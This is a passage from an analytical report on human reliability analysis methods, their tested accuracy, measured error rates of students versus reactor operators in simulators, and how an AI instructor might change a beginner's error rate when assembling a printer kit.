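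Some steps allow no second attempt, such as cutting a belt to length or drilling a hole in a part with no spare, so testing afterwards can't improve the odds of success. If the kit has ten of these steps and all are plain, a beginner with THERP's HEP of 0.004 completes all ten without error 96% of the time. If all ten need judgement, at SPAR-H's HEP of 0.1, the success rate is 35%.

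## How well the methods predict trained workers

The forecasts for the printer kit all depend on HEPs that engineers produced for trained workers. These HEPs are unlikely to be more accurate for beginners than for trained workers, so their accuracy in tests on trained workers is a rough upper limit on their accuracy for beginners.

A method can rank tasks correctly and still get the probabilities wrong. If an analyst gives three tasks HEPs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the true values are 0.003, 0.03 and 0.3, the ranking is correct but each estimate is a third of the true value.

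For a long time engineers had little data to test their estimates against. In *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984) asked experts to estimate human error probabilities for 35 tasks at boiling water reactors. The experts' estimates were consistent and agreed fairly well with estimates from other sources. But Comer and colleagues point out that nobody had observed error frequencies for these tasks, so the agreement did not show that the estimates were right.

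### Tests against known error rates

Barry Kirwan, who later developed NARA, and his colleagues ran the best-known test of these methods in the 1990s. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes it in detail. Kirwan's team chose 30 tasks from a database of human errors. The error rates for 29 tasks came from observation in plants or simulators, and the rate for the other came from expert judgement. Thirty experienced analysts had two days to estimate the error probabilities without knowing the true values. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear industry.

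On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true value. The share ranged from 60% to 87% for individual analysts. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk* reports that the best result with HEART was 77%, or 23 of the 30 tasks. Bell and Holroyd report that no method outperformed the others. JHEDI's estimates were the most cautious, followed by HEART's and then THERP's.

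A factor of 10 is a generous standard. If the true HEP is 0.003, any estimate from 0.0003 to 0.03 meets it, yet more than a quarter of the estimates did not meet it. If the estimates are lognormally distributed and centred on the true value, and 72% are within a factor of 10, then only about 39% are within a factor of 3.

The analysts judged their own accuracy correctly only 23% of the time. When they were wrong, they were overconfident roughly as often as they were underconfident.

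Kirwan's tasks were practised actions and rule-following, mostly of the kind found in maintenance, so they are a reasonable match for the plain steps of a printer kit. Because Kirwan left out tasks that require reasoning about an unfamiliar problem, his results provide little evidence about the steps that need judgement, which caused most of the failures in the printer example.

In one of two smaller tests from outside the nuclear industry, Maguire used HEART to estimate error rates for aircrew tasks such as landing and hovering, and compared them with US Army safety records. The estimates were within a factor of 10, but Maguire first had to adjust the records because crews seldom report harmless errors.

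Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated manufacturing plant, in which they had to shut machines down in time for maintenance. They failed 2.9% of the time. THERP's estimates were somewhat too low, at 1.6% with a multiplier of 2 and 2.4% with a multiplier of 3. This is one of the few tests in which the participants were not expert operators. However, they had an incentive to delay the shutdown to finish more parts, and Boring and colleagues doubt that a deliberate delay counts as an error.

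Zimolong also varied the participants' motivation, workload and information load across twelve conditions. THERP had no suitable factors for these differences, so it could produce only one overall HEP. Non-specialist judges ranked the twelve conditions by difficulty, but their ranking correlated only 0.38 with the actual one.

### Disagreement between analysts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) lists two frequent criticisms of the field: practitioners treat human performance inconsistently, and the methods make different assumptions, which can lead to different results.

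The European benchmark exercise of the 1980s gave strong evidence for the first criticism. Fifteen teams analysed maintenance tests and an emergency at a German reactor. In the last round of the maintenance analysis, every team used the same complete model of one human failure event and only had to estimate its HEP, but the estimates still differed considerably. According to Boring and colleagues, teams using THERP sometimes looked in different tables and often chose different entries from the same table. For omissions, the HEP can change tenfold depending on how long a list the analyst assumes and how carefully the analyst expects the worker to check it off.

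THERP nevertheless produced the best agreement between teams of any method in the exercise. If the teams had given uncertainty bounds instead of only single values, some of their estimates might have overlapped. The exercise had no measured error rates, so it could not show which team was closest to the truth.

### Crews in the Halden simulator

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises a later project in which regulators and research institutes from ten countries compared predictions with the performance of real crews. Fourteen licensed crews worked through four emergencies in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden in Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how they would do on 15 human failure events. The analysts did not know the crews' results, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

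Two of the emergencies began with a burst tube in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor turns water to steam. In the simple version, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator as required. In the harder version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 did not meet the requirement. The crews and the required action were the same, so the missing information probably accounts for most of the difference.

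The analysts' HEPs for the same event varied significantly between methods, even though the organisers had defined each event strictly. Many analyses ranked the events in the wrong order, especially in the burst-tube emergencies. Some gave HEPs less than a factor of 10 apart to events of very different difficulty.

For the hardest events, several estimates were much too low. The NRC says this was likely because some analysts had not considered diagnosis, and others had correctly identified what would make the event difficult but had not raised the HEP to match.

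In another of the emergencies, the steam generators were losing their water supply and most of the water level readings were false. Some crews watched the readings but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water that they didn't realise the generators were running dry. A guided beginner could make a similar mistake by concentrating on the current instruction and missing signs that something else has gone wrong.

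Every crew that started emergency cooling too late to keep the generators from drying out still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had used THERP's dependence equations and predicted that a crew that failed once would be much more likely to fail again. New information from the plant seems to have helped the crews recover. An AI instructor that detects a fault and changes its instructions might have the same effect.

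The study could test only high HEPs. If an event's true HEP were 0.05, all 14 crews would still succeed about half the time. Fourteen successes therefore can't show whether the HEP is 0.05 or 0.0005, and the HEPs that matter most for single steps lie between those values.

### The American follow-up

At Halden, most methods had only one team of analysts, so it was hard to tell whether a bad prediction came from the method or from the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by assigning two or three teams to each of four methods, for a total of nine teams. Four crews from an American power station worked through three emergencies in their own training simulator. The analysts could visit the plant and interview its instructors, which had not been possible at Halden.

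Predictions were better than in the Halden study. In most cases the predicted HEPs fell as the events became easier, and the teams disagreed less, though still significantly on every event. Some of the analysts had taken part in the Halden study and may have learned from it.

Teams using ASEP, Swain's shortened version of THERP, gave somewhat more consistent HEPs than teams using SPAR-H. SPAR-H has fixed levels, but analysts still have to decide which PSF covers a given difficulty and how severe it is. Forester and colleagues found that such decisions were a source of disagreement.

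In several cases, teams using the same method reached similar HEPs but disagreed about why the crew might fail, or about how much of the risk came from diagnosis rather than action. The teams also formed different impressions from their interviews with the plant's instructors. When estimates match despite such differences, the match is partly luck and may not hold for the next task.

### Licence examinations

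Licence examinations provide far more data than either simulator study. American reactor operators must requalify regularly, partly in a simulator, where an examiner passes or fails them on each safety-critical task. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) compiles the results of 4,071 such tasks. Operators failed 45 of them, or 1.1%. Given the sample size, the true rate probably lies between 0.8% and 1.5%.

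Gore and colleagues then had experienced examiners use ASEP to estimate HEPs for all 45 failed tasks and for a random sample of 162 tasks. On average the estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. This is a good result, because Swain intended ASEP to be somewhat cautious. The estimates were also clearly related to the true failure rates, so examiners using ASEP could distinguish harder tasks from easier ones to some extent.

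In Gore and colleagues' test of ASEP, low HEP estimates were about right, but high ones were considerably too high. At Halden, the estimates for the hardest events were often too low. The type of task may explain the difference. Gore and colleagues tested the part of ASEP that covers actions after a diagnosis, whereas the hardest events at Halden required operators to work out what was happening from faulty readings. The methods may therefore overestimate how much difficult conditions affect simple actions and underestimate how easily people misread a confusing situation.

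If that is right, the forecasts for the printer kit could overstate errors on the plain steps and understate them on some of the judgements.

The 1.1% applies to one operator carrying out a critical task, which usually has several parts, so the error rate for a single step must be lower. It also excludes help from the rest of the crew. On the other hand, the operators knew they were being tested, and Gore and colleagues draw no conclusions about how they would perform in a real accident. The examination reports contained little information about each plant, and the examiners filled the gaps from long experience of watching operators pass and fail, so an analyst without that experience might do worse.

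### Error databases from simulators

Researchers have long tried to replace the older HEPs with counts of operators' errors in simulators. *Simulator data on human error probabilities*, an early conference paper, describes computer tapes that recorded every control an operator touched during a simulated accident. The researchers searched the tapes for omissions and wrong actions to calculate HEPs for the types of step in the THERP handbook.

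The largest current projects, SACADA (run by the NRC) and HuREX (run by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute), collect data from licensed operators in full-scale control room simulators. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) estimates HEPs from both databases. The NRC has also had Idaho National Laboratory re-examine the HuREX data to see how automation, self-checking and peer checking affect reliability in fully digital control rooms.

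The main advantage of these databases is their size. If a task has an HEP of 0.001, a researcher would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one error. No experiment can put enough crews through a single emergency, but a database can combine thousands of similar steps from routine training sessions, so it can test low HEPs that could not be tested at Halden. But the operators are all licensed, so the data do not show how much a lack of training raises an HEP.

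### Ranking and absolute accuracy

The tests give different answers on ranking and on absolute values:

| Test | Ranking of tasks | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Kirwan's 30 tasks | Significant correlation with true values for 23 of 30 analysts | 72% within a factor of 10 |
| Halden simulator | Often wrong | Too low for several of the hardest events |
| American simulator study | Mostly right | Significant disagreement on every event |
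| Licence examinations | Positive correlation with true values | About twice too high on average |

Ranking steps is easier when their true error probabilities are far apart. The methods can probably distinguish the steps that require a beginner to use judgement from the plain ones, which is useful when deciding where to add a check. They are unlikely to show reliably which of two similar plain steps is riskier.

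Plant risk models can tolerate considerable error in absolute HEPs. HEART's nominal HEPs run from 0.00002 to 0.55, so an estimate within a factor of 10 still narrows the possibilities considerably. Boring and colleagues therefore regard Kirwan's 72% as a sign of high precision. If one operator error contributes 1% of a plant's total risk, tripling its HEP raises the total by only about 2%. Analysts also use deliberately high HEPs for screening, as Bell and Holroyd describe for ASEP. If a task makes no real difference to the plant's risk even with a high HEP, they can ignore it.

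This defence is sound for most plant models, but screening works only if the figures are pessimistic. The NRC found that none of the methods at Halden gave consistently high HEPs.

### A threefold error over 200 steps

A forecast for a long procedure is much less forgiving. The table below shows the chance of completing 200 independent steps without an error if the true HEP differs from the analyst's estimate:

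| Estimated HEP | True value 10 times lower | 3 times lower | Estimate correct | 3 times higher | True value 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 94% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.003 | 94% | 82% | 55% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 51% | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

If the true error probability is up to three times higher or lower than an estimate of 0.003, the success rate could be anywhere from 16%, where most people fail, to 82%, where most succeed. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, which would still have counted as accurate in Kirwan's test, the success rate could be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

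Errors in the estimates only partly cancel out over many different steps. If the analyst gives all 200 steps an HEP of 0.003, but the true value is 0.001 for half of them and 0.009 for the other half, the predicted chance of success is 55% and the true chance is 37%. This is because the underestimated steps add more errors than the overestimated ones remove. An error that affects every step, such as the wrong multiplier for inexperience, does not cancel at all.

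A fairly small experiment could estimate the HEP for beginners more accurately than any of the methods. If 100 beginners each carried out 20 similar steps, there would be 2,000 opportunities for error. With a true HEP of 0.003, they would make about six errors, which would give an estimated range of roughly 0.001 to 0.0065. Both ends of that range are within about a factor of 3 of the true value. The analysts in Kirwan's test probably came that close less than half the time.

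## Measured error rates of beginners and untrained people

Since 2020, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University in South Korea have had students and professional reactor operators follow the same written procedures on simplified plant simulators, and have counted both groups' errors. Through this programme, the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP), they want to learn how far cheap data from students can supplement scarce data from operators. The experiments provide a direct measurement of the ratio between beginners' and professionals' error rates, which THERP, HEART and SPAR-H can only estimate.

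### Students and operators on the same simulator

*A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 students with 20 operators from Korean nuclear plants. The operators had between 3 and 36 years of experience. The students were new to the work, but they were in the last year of a nuclear engineering degree or in graduate school and had taken courses in reactor theory, reactor control and simulator operation.

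Each participant worked alone on the Rancor Microworld, a laptop program that simulates a small nuclear plant, and followed paper procedures. The students first trained for about three hours, including a test run, and the operators for about two. Each person then worked through six short scenarios, three routine (such as starting up the reactor) and three with a fault. Any departure from the expected action, such as leaving something out, choosing the wrong control or acting too early, counted as an error, even if the person later corrected it.

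The students made 78 errors in 8,307 tasks, an HEP of 0.0094, and the operators made 54 in 8,368, an HEP of 0.0065. The students' rate was about 1.5 times the operators'. If the errors were independent, the true ratio would probably lie between 1.0 and 2.1. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that, because a few careless people can account for many errors.

A "task" in these experiments is very small. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022), a second report on the same experiment, gives the example of opening a valve by 10%. The HEPs are therefore close to the HEP of a single step, which is the figure needed to make a forecast for a long procedure.

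In this second report, Park and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the experience factor in human reliability analysis. The average error rate across scenarios was 0.009 for students and 0.006 for operators, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046). Faults made little difference to the error rate, which averaged 0.008 in scenarios with a fault and 0.007 in routine ones. The students reported a heavier workload than the operators throughout, so an ordinary task load may already feel high to a student.

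The comparison probably understates the value of experience on familiar equipment. The operators knew nuclear plants well, but Rancor was new to them too, and they had only two hours of training on it. Their lead over the students might be larger on the control panel they use every day.

### A more complex simulator

*INL's Human Reliability Analysis Data Collection Based on the SHEEP Framework* (Park, 2022) reports a similar experiment with 16 students and 16 operators on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which has more complex systems, displays and tasks than Rancor. The students' average error rate per task was 0.0168 and the operators' was 0.0051, a ratio of 3.3. Dividing each group's total errors by its total tasks instead gives a ratio of 2.9.

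The operators did about as well on the complex simulator as on the simple one, where their average error rate was 0.0059. The students did much worse on the complex simulator, with an average of 0.0168 compared with 0.0095 on the simple one. Park concludes that complexity affects people less the more experience they have.

This is hard to reconcile with the way SPAR-H and HEART combine factors. If complexity and inexperience each had a fixed multiplier, moving to the complex simulator would raise both groups' HEPs by the same proportion. Instead, it raised the students' HEP by nearly 80% and left the operators' roughly unchanged. The choice of simulator may explain some of this difference, because the Compact Nuclear Simulator imitates a Westinghouse reactor and the operators held licences for Westinghouse reactors.

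### The kind of step

The averages hide large differences between kinds of task. These are the HEPs for the main ones, with omissions and wrong actions added together:

| Kind of task | Rancor, students | Rancor, operators | Complex simulator, students | Complex simulator, operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking an indicator | 0.004 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
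| Moving to another step of the procedure | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Single plain action, such as switching a pump on | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Setting a control to a point on a scale | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Adjusting a control as the plant responds | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| Identifying the state of the plant | – | – | 0.30 | 0 |

For the complex simulator, the errors listed by kind do not add up exactly to Park's totals, so the last two columns are approximate.

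In plain actions the students were as reliable as the operators. On Rancor each group made two errors in about 1,300 attempts, and on the complex simulator each made eight in about 1,000. With so few errors, the true ratio of student to operator error rates could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5, but this range excludes ratios of 3, 10 and 17. This result supports THERP's multiplier of 1 for a novice doing step-by-step work under an ordinary task load.

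The choice of simulator affected the error rate far more than whether the person was a student or an operator. For both groups, the HEP for a plain action was more than five times as high on the complex simulator as on Rancor. At the Rancor rate, a student or an operator would complete the 180 plain steps of the printer kit without error 76% of the time. At the complex simulator's rates, a student would do so 22% of the time and an operator 25%.

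Neither group made any errors on five kinds of Rancor task, including reading alarms, comparing readings and following trends. These tasks made up nearly half of the total. The students made no errors in 3,870 attempts, so their HEP for this kind of work is probably below 0.0008, which is lower than most of THERP's figures for trained staff.

Most errors came from tasks that require judging an amount. Setting a control to a point on a scale and adjusting it as the plant responded made up only 7% of the tasks on Rancor, but accounted for 58% of the students' errors and 59% of the operators'. The students failed half of the adjusting tasks and the operators about a third. The students' error rate was only 1.4 times the operators', but when HEPs are this high, even a small ratio means many fewer successful runs for the beginner.

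Students did worst relative to operators when they had to interpret what they saw. On the complex simulator, they made nine errors in 30 attempts to identify the state of the plant, while the operators made none in 30. Thirty attempts are too few to determine the ratio between their error rates precisely. The operators' true HEP could be as high as 0.1, so the students' rate is probably at least three times theirs and may be well over 10 times. The students' HEP of 0.30 is three times SPAR-H's figure for diagnosis by someone with low experience. If each of the 20 judgement steps in the printer kit were this hard, fewer than one beginner in 1,000 would get them all right. Deciding whether a belt is tight enough is surely easier than working out what is wrong with a reactor, but nobody has measured how much easier.

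### Omissions and acts nobody asked for

Students and operators also made different types of error. On Rancor the students left out four tasks, while the operators left out 16. On the complex simulator, all eight errors that operators made in plain actions were omissions, but six of the students' eight were wrong actions. This is possibly because experienced people rely more on memory and less on written instructions. Park and colleagues explain the low number of omissions on Rancor overall differently, saying that a simple system gives people fewer chances to leave something out.

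If beginners do follow the written procedure more closely, an analyst who adopts THERP's emphasis on omissions will look for the wrong errors. Most of the wrong actions on Rancor were what Park and colleagues call rule violations. During start-up, for example, two students and an operator read the instruction but went on to the next step before the reactor had reached the required level.

The students also made more errors in a category called "other manipulation". They made ten on Rancor, compared with the operators' two, and four on the complex simulator, compared with the operators' one. The ratio over the two experiments is nearly 5, one of the highest in the data, though the numbers are small. On Rancor this category has no count of opportunities, apparently because it covers acts that no instruction called for. Analysts using THERP usually leave such acts out, but this category accounts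 for about one in eight of the students' errors on Rancor.

Eye-movement recordings are consistent with this. According to Park, operators concentrated on the readings that mattered in the scenario while monitoring the whole display. Students tended to search the control window for options and to look for changes after they had operated something.

### How fast practice helps

In *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023), 16 nuclear engineering students used Rancor four times, about two weeks apart. Each time, they worked through four scenarios from the same set of ten. The table gives their average error rate, its ratio to the operators' rate of 0.0059 in the earlier experiment, and the chance of completing 200 independent steps without an error at the students' rate.

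| Occasion | Errors per task | Ratio to operators | Error-free over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0236 | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| Second | 0.0125 | 2.1 | 8% |
| Third | 0.0075 | 1.3 | 22% |
| Fourth | 0.0067 | 1.1 | 26% |
| Operators | 0.0059 | 1 | 31% |

The error rate almost halved after one session and fell by more than two thirds after two. In the earlier experiment a scenario had about 70 tasks, so one session of four scenarios is roughly 280 tasks. By that measure, the students needed about 600 tasks to come close to the operators. A beginner who builds a single printer from 200 steps would finish with less practice than one session provides.

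Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between students and operators from the second session onwards, but a test with only 16 students could easily miss a twofold difference. The students were still slower in the fourth session, taking 6.5 seconds per task where the operators had taken 4.8. This delay would hardly matter for a guided beginner with no deadline.

The improvement may be unusually fast because the sessions had much in common. Sixteen runs drawn from ten scenarios must include repeats, and all six fault scenarios use the same reactor shutdown procedure. The students were therefore practising particular sequences as well as learning the simulator. A long procedure with little repetition offers less opportunity for this kind of practice.

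The first-session rate of 0.0236 is also puzzling, because it is about two and a half times the 0.0095 that students from the same department averaged in the earlier experiment. Those students had done practice sessions and a test run first, while Yang and colleagues describe no practice before the first session. If that is the reason, an hour or two of practice accounts for the whole difference between a ratio of 4 and a ratio of 1.6. But the two groups of students may simply have differed.

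Students did not always judge their own understanding well. In the repeated sessions, they rated their awareness of the situation much higher than the operators rated theirs, even in the first session, when the students made four times as many errors. Yang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. In the first Rancor experiment, however, the students' ratings were slightly lower than the operators'. Which result is typical matters to instructors who rely on beginners to ask for help when confused.

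### Training and experience in IDHEAS

The NRC has tried to broaden the evidence for human reliability analysis. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, sorts published results into 27 tables. It draws on plant records, simulators, work outside the nuclear industry, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. One table covers training and experience, another covers the lowest measured HEPs, and another covers the combined effect of several factors.

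The method that uses these data has no single multiplier for inexperience. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, splits a task into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams. Each can fail separately. Inexperience enters the calculation in two places. The first is the familiarity of the situation, which sets a base HEP:

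| Situation | Noticing | Understanding or deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and well trained | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Trained for, but infrequent | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Some unfamiliar elements | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar and rarely performed | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| No procedure and no mental model | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

The second is a set of weights for training, which multiply the base HEP:

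| Training | Noticing | Understanding or deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequately trained professional | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newly qualified, not yet expert | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Too little training, no qualifying exam | 1.8 | 3 | 6.1 |
| No hands-on training | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Not trained to look for confirmation before dismissing critical data | – | 10 | – |

The weight of 3 for a newly qualified worker has the same value and almost the same wording as HEART's multiplier for inexperience, so it probably comes from HEART and does not confirm it independently. The row for too little training fits a guided beginner better. Its weight is higher for acting than for understanding, the reverse of SPAR-H's multipliers of 3 for action and 10 for diagnosis. It also conflicts with the simulator results, in which students matched operators at simple actions but did worse at interpretation. But because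 the base HEPs are higher for understanding, IDHEAS-ECA still usually predicts that beginners will make more errors of understanding than of action.

Suppose a guided beginner carries out one plain action in a long but straightforward procedure, for which the NRC gives a base HEP of 0.001. The weight of 6.1 for too little training raises the HEP to 0.006. If the analyst also rates the situation as unfamiliar and rarely performed, the base rises to 0.034 and the HEP to 0.21. The students' measured HEPs for plain actions were between 0.0015 and 0.008, so the first estimate is about right for them and the second is far too high. The second estimate may not be a fair test of IDHEAS-ECA, which is meant for critical tasks within a human failure event, and these are usually larger than operating one valve or switch.

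The NRC's literature search also found very little about people who lack the skills for a job. IDHEAS-ECA gives a weight of 1.1 both to assigning someone without the right skills and to having a decision-maker without the required qualifications. The NRC explains that 1.1 is a placeholder for cases in which research shows a harmful effect but gives no numbers, so the weight is not evidence that a lack of skill raises the HEP by 10%.

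### Adding the factors instead of multiplying them

IDHEAS-ECA also differs from HEART and SPAR-H in how it combines weights. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, give the formula. Leaving aside recovery, it is

HEP = base HEP × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …]

where each W is the weight of one factor. Too little training (6.1) and no hands-on training (1.5) together multiply the HEP for acting by 1 + 5.1 + 0.5 = 6.6, whereas multiplying the two weights would give 9.2. The gap widens as the weights grow. HEART's multipliers for inexperience and unfamiliarity, 3 and 17, multiply to 51 but would add up to only 19.

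A beginner has many factors against him at once, so whether their weights are added or multiplied can matter more than the weights themselves. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of human reliability methods and found that most had no strong views on the question. The developers generally described multiplication as a historical convention. The few papers that have tested the question seem to favour addition, but most of the developers believed that the factors affect one another, which might justify multiplying. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time. They also found no other method that divides factors into base HEPs and weights as IDHEAS-ECA does, and they want more data before treating that division as justified.

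The two SHEEP experiments are a small test of this kind, since they vary both experience and complexity. Neither rule fits them well, because the operators' HEP should rise with simulator complexity under both addition and multiplication, and it did not. The NRC's re-examination of HuREX also includes the SHEEP data, but does not use them to measure the effect of inexperience.

### Is 1, 3, 10 or 17 closest?

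For a whole procedure with a mixture of steps, a multiplier of 3 is the closest of the four to the measured ratios, which range from about 1.5 on a simple simulator after a few hours of preparation to 4 in a first session. The operators made about 6 errors per 1,000 tasks, so a multiplier of 10 or 17 for every step would give about 60 or 100. Even the least practised students made only 24.

But a single multiplier is a poor summary, because 1 fits better than 3 for plain actions, while 10 is plausible for interpreting a confusing situation. This supports SPAR-H's use of separate values for action and diagnosis, though its 3 for action looks slightly high for people like these students. HEART's 17 for unfamiliarity might be right for a few difficult judgements, but the experiments give no reason to apply it throughout a procedure.

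For the printer kit, an analyst could therefore reasonably use THERP's unadjusted error probability of 0.004 for the plain steps and concentrate on the judgement steps, where the ratio is larger and less certain.

Ratios also carry over between settings better than absolute rates do. Park and colleagues compared Rancor with the full-scale simulators in HuREX. The overall rates look similar, with 189 errors in 31,962 tasks in HuREX, or 0.0059 per task, but the rates for individual kinds of task differ by up to a factor of about sixty. The rate of 0.0015 for a plain action on Rancor is therefore not a reliable estimate for work at a bench.

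### People with no background at all

The students in these experiments had spent years learning how a reactor works. Someone using a home diagnostic test or an emergency auto-injector for the first time may know nothing about the subject and has not practiced. For such people, a ratio between 1.5 and 4 is probably a minimum.

The same equipment could provide the missing comparison. Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2025) write in *Rancor-HUNTER* that people with no nuclear background can produce useful data on Rancor after 30 minutes of training, and that longer training can narrow the gap between them and operators. Rancor now also has on-screen procedures that record errors automatically, which removes much of the work of counting them from video.

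Devices for the public have the advantage of many users, but they have few steps, and an overall success rate gives little information about any single step. If 80% of users completed a five-step test correctly, the average HEP would be 0.044 per step. If half did, it would be 0.13. Either way, one awkward step, such as judging how much liquid is enough or how long to hold the injector in place, might cause nearly all the failures. Applying the average to 200 steps of another kind would then give a badly wrong result.

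Resuscitation guided by an emergency dispatcher is the closest older parallel to an AI instructor. The dispatcher decides what needs doing and gives the caller instructions one at a time, usually without being able to see the patient. The simulator results suggest that this guidance should help more with choosing and ordering the actions than with performing chest compressions. Inexperience did the most damage to interpretation in the simulators, and the dispatcher relieves the caller of deciding what to do and in what order. But the caller must still keep compressions at the right depth and speed for minutes at a time. Even operators found this kind of continuous adjustment difficult, and a dispatcher who cannot see how deep the compressions are can do little to correct them by telephone. A fair comparison of guided and unguided callers would need to score the order of actions and the quality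 of the compressions separately.

These tasks are all short. A Rancor scenario lasts five to ten minutes, and each one starts with a fresh plant, so an error in one cannot affect the next. At the students' overall error rate of 0.0094, about half of 70-task scenarios and about 15% of 200-step procedures would be free of errors. The second figure assumes that the rate stays the same for hours. Practice during the procedure would raise the share completed without error, while tiredness, interruptions or an unnoticed early error would lower it.

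## Choosing the factors when an AI gives the instructions

Participants in the Idaho experiments worked alone from fixed paper procedures. An AI instructor can repeat or reword an instruction, adapt it to the equipment on the bench and, with a camera, inspect the result. Analysts can describe most of these differences with SPAR-H's eight performance shaping factors (PSFs), but the method does not account for the instructor's errors.

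An AI that gives instructions could fit under several factors. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, note that SPAR-H's ergonomics factor already includes the adequacy of computer software, so an AI could go there. It could also go under complexity, under experience and training, or, if people come to treat it more like a colleague than a program, under teamwork, a factor in a method for the petroleum industry. The choice affects the result, because SPAR-H multiplies the HEP for action by 10 for poor ergonomics but only by 3 for low experience. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors, because nobody had AI in mind when setting the existing values.

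### What the instructor changes

The ratings in this table are judgements about a beginner at a workbench. No experiment has tested them.

| Factor | Possible benefit of an AI instructor | Possible drawback | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Full instructions, one at a time, repeated on request | May be wrong or not fit the equipment | Nominal, with instructor errors counted separately |
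| Experience and training | Supplies knowledge the beginner lacks | Gives no practice with tools | Low for action, between low and nominal for diagnosis |
| Complexity | Splits up the work and keeps track of progress | The beginner must operate the AI as well | Nominal |
| Stress | Help is always at hand | Interruptions and confusing corrections | Nominal, or high if the work is dangerous |
| Available time | Less time spent searching for answers | Waiting for a reply while glue sets | Nominal |
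| Ergonomics | Can explain an unclear label | Leaves the tools and parts as they are | Same as without the AI |
| Fitness for duty | Can suggest a break | Cannot make a tired person alert | Same as without the AI |
| Work processes | Can watch every step | The beginner may stop checking | Nominal |

Procedures have the strongest case for a better than nominal rating. THERP's lowest HEP for omissions is for instructions spoken one at a time, and SPAR-H halves the HEP for diagnosis when a procedure helps people work out what is wrong. But people have usually reviewed and tested a plant's procedures, whereas an AI may compose each instruction on the spot. *Vid2Coach* (2025) describes an assistant that turns how-to videos into instructions and follows the user's progress through a live camera. Its descriptions of ten cooking videos contained fewer invented details than a vision model's ordinary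 descriptions, which often included them. An analyst could treat such errors as a poor procedure and multiply every HEP by 5, but this would count the AI's errors as the beginner's and raise the HEP just as much for steps where the advice was correct.

The AI takes over only part of the diagnosis. To decide whether a belt is tight enough, somebody has to know how far a properly tightened belt gives, press this one, and compare. The AI can supply the standard and make the comparison, but the beginner has to press the belt and describe the result. If the description is wrong, the AI can reason correctly and still reach the wrong answer. HEART separates these problems more clearly than SPAR-H. It has a multiplier of 5 for an unclear standard of performance, which an AI could largely remove, and one of 4 for poor feedback, which the AI can reduce only if it can see or measure the result.

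The multiplier of 3 for low experience should stay for action, because advice does not make a beginner's hands steadier. On Rancor, even professional operators failed about a third of the tasks that needed continuous adjustment. The beginner is also the only one who can feel a screw turn too easily or smell hot plastic, and the AI cannot respond to either unless the beginner reports it.

An AI instructor could raise or lower stress and time pressure. Skogstad and colleagues cite the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger on last-minute runway changes, which now require the crew to reset several systems. A skilled pilot could work out the change faster and with less effort without those systems. A beginner who has to point a camera, phrase a question and wait for an answer while holding two parts together has a similar problem. But someone who is stuck and alone would probably find the work less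 stressful with an instructor.

### The printer kit recalculated

Under SPAR-H, a beginner's HEP in the 200-step printer kit was 0.003 for each of the 180 plain steps and 0.1 for each of the 20 judgement steps. The next table keeps the HEP for plain steps at 0.003 and varies the HEP for judgement steps. It also adds an instructor error, the probability that at a given step the AI gives a wrong instruction and the beginner follows it, permanently spoiling the result. The calculated results depend on these assumptions and are not forecasts.

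| Assumed effect of the AI | HEP per judgement | Instructor error per step | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with judgements | 0.1 | 0 | 7% |
| Counts as a procedure that aids diagnosis | 0.05 | 0 | 21% |
| Makes up fully for lack of training in diagnosis | 0.01 | 0 | 48% |
| The same | 0.01 | 0.001 | 39% |
| The same | 0.01 | 0.005 | 17% |
| The same | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6% |

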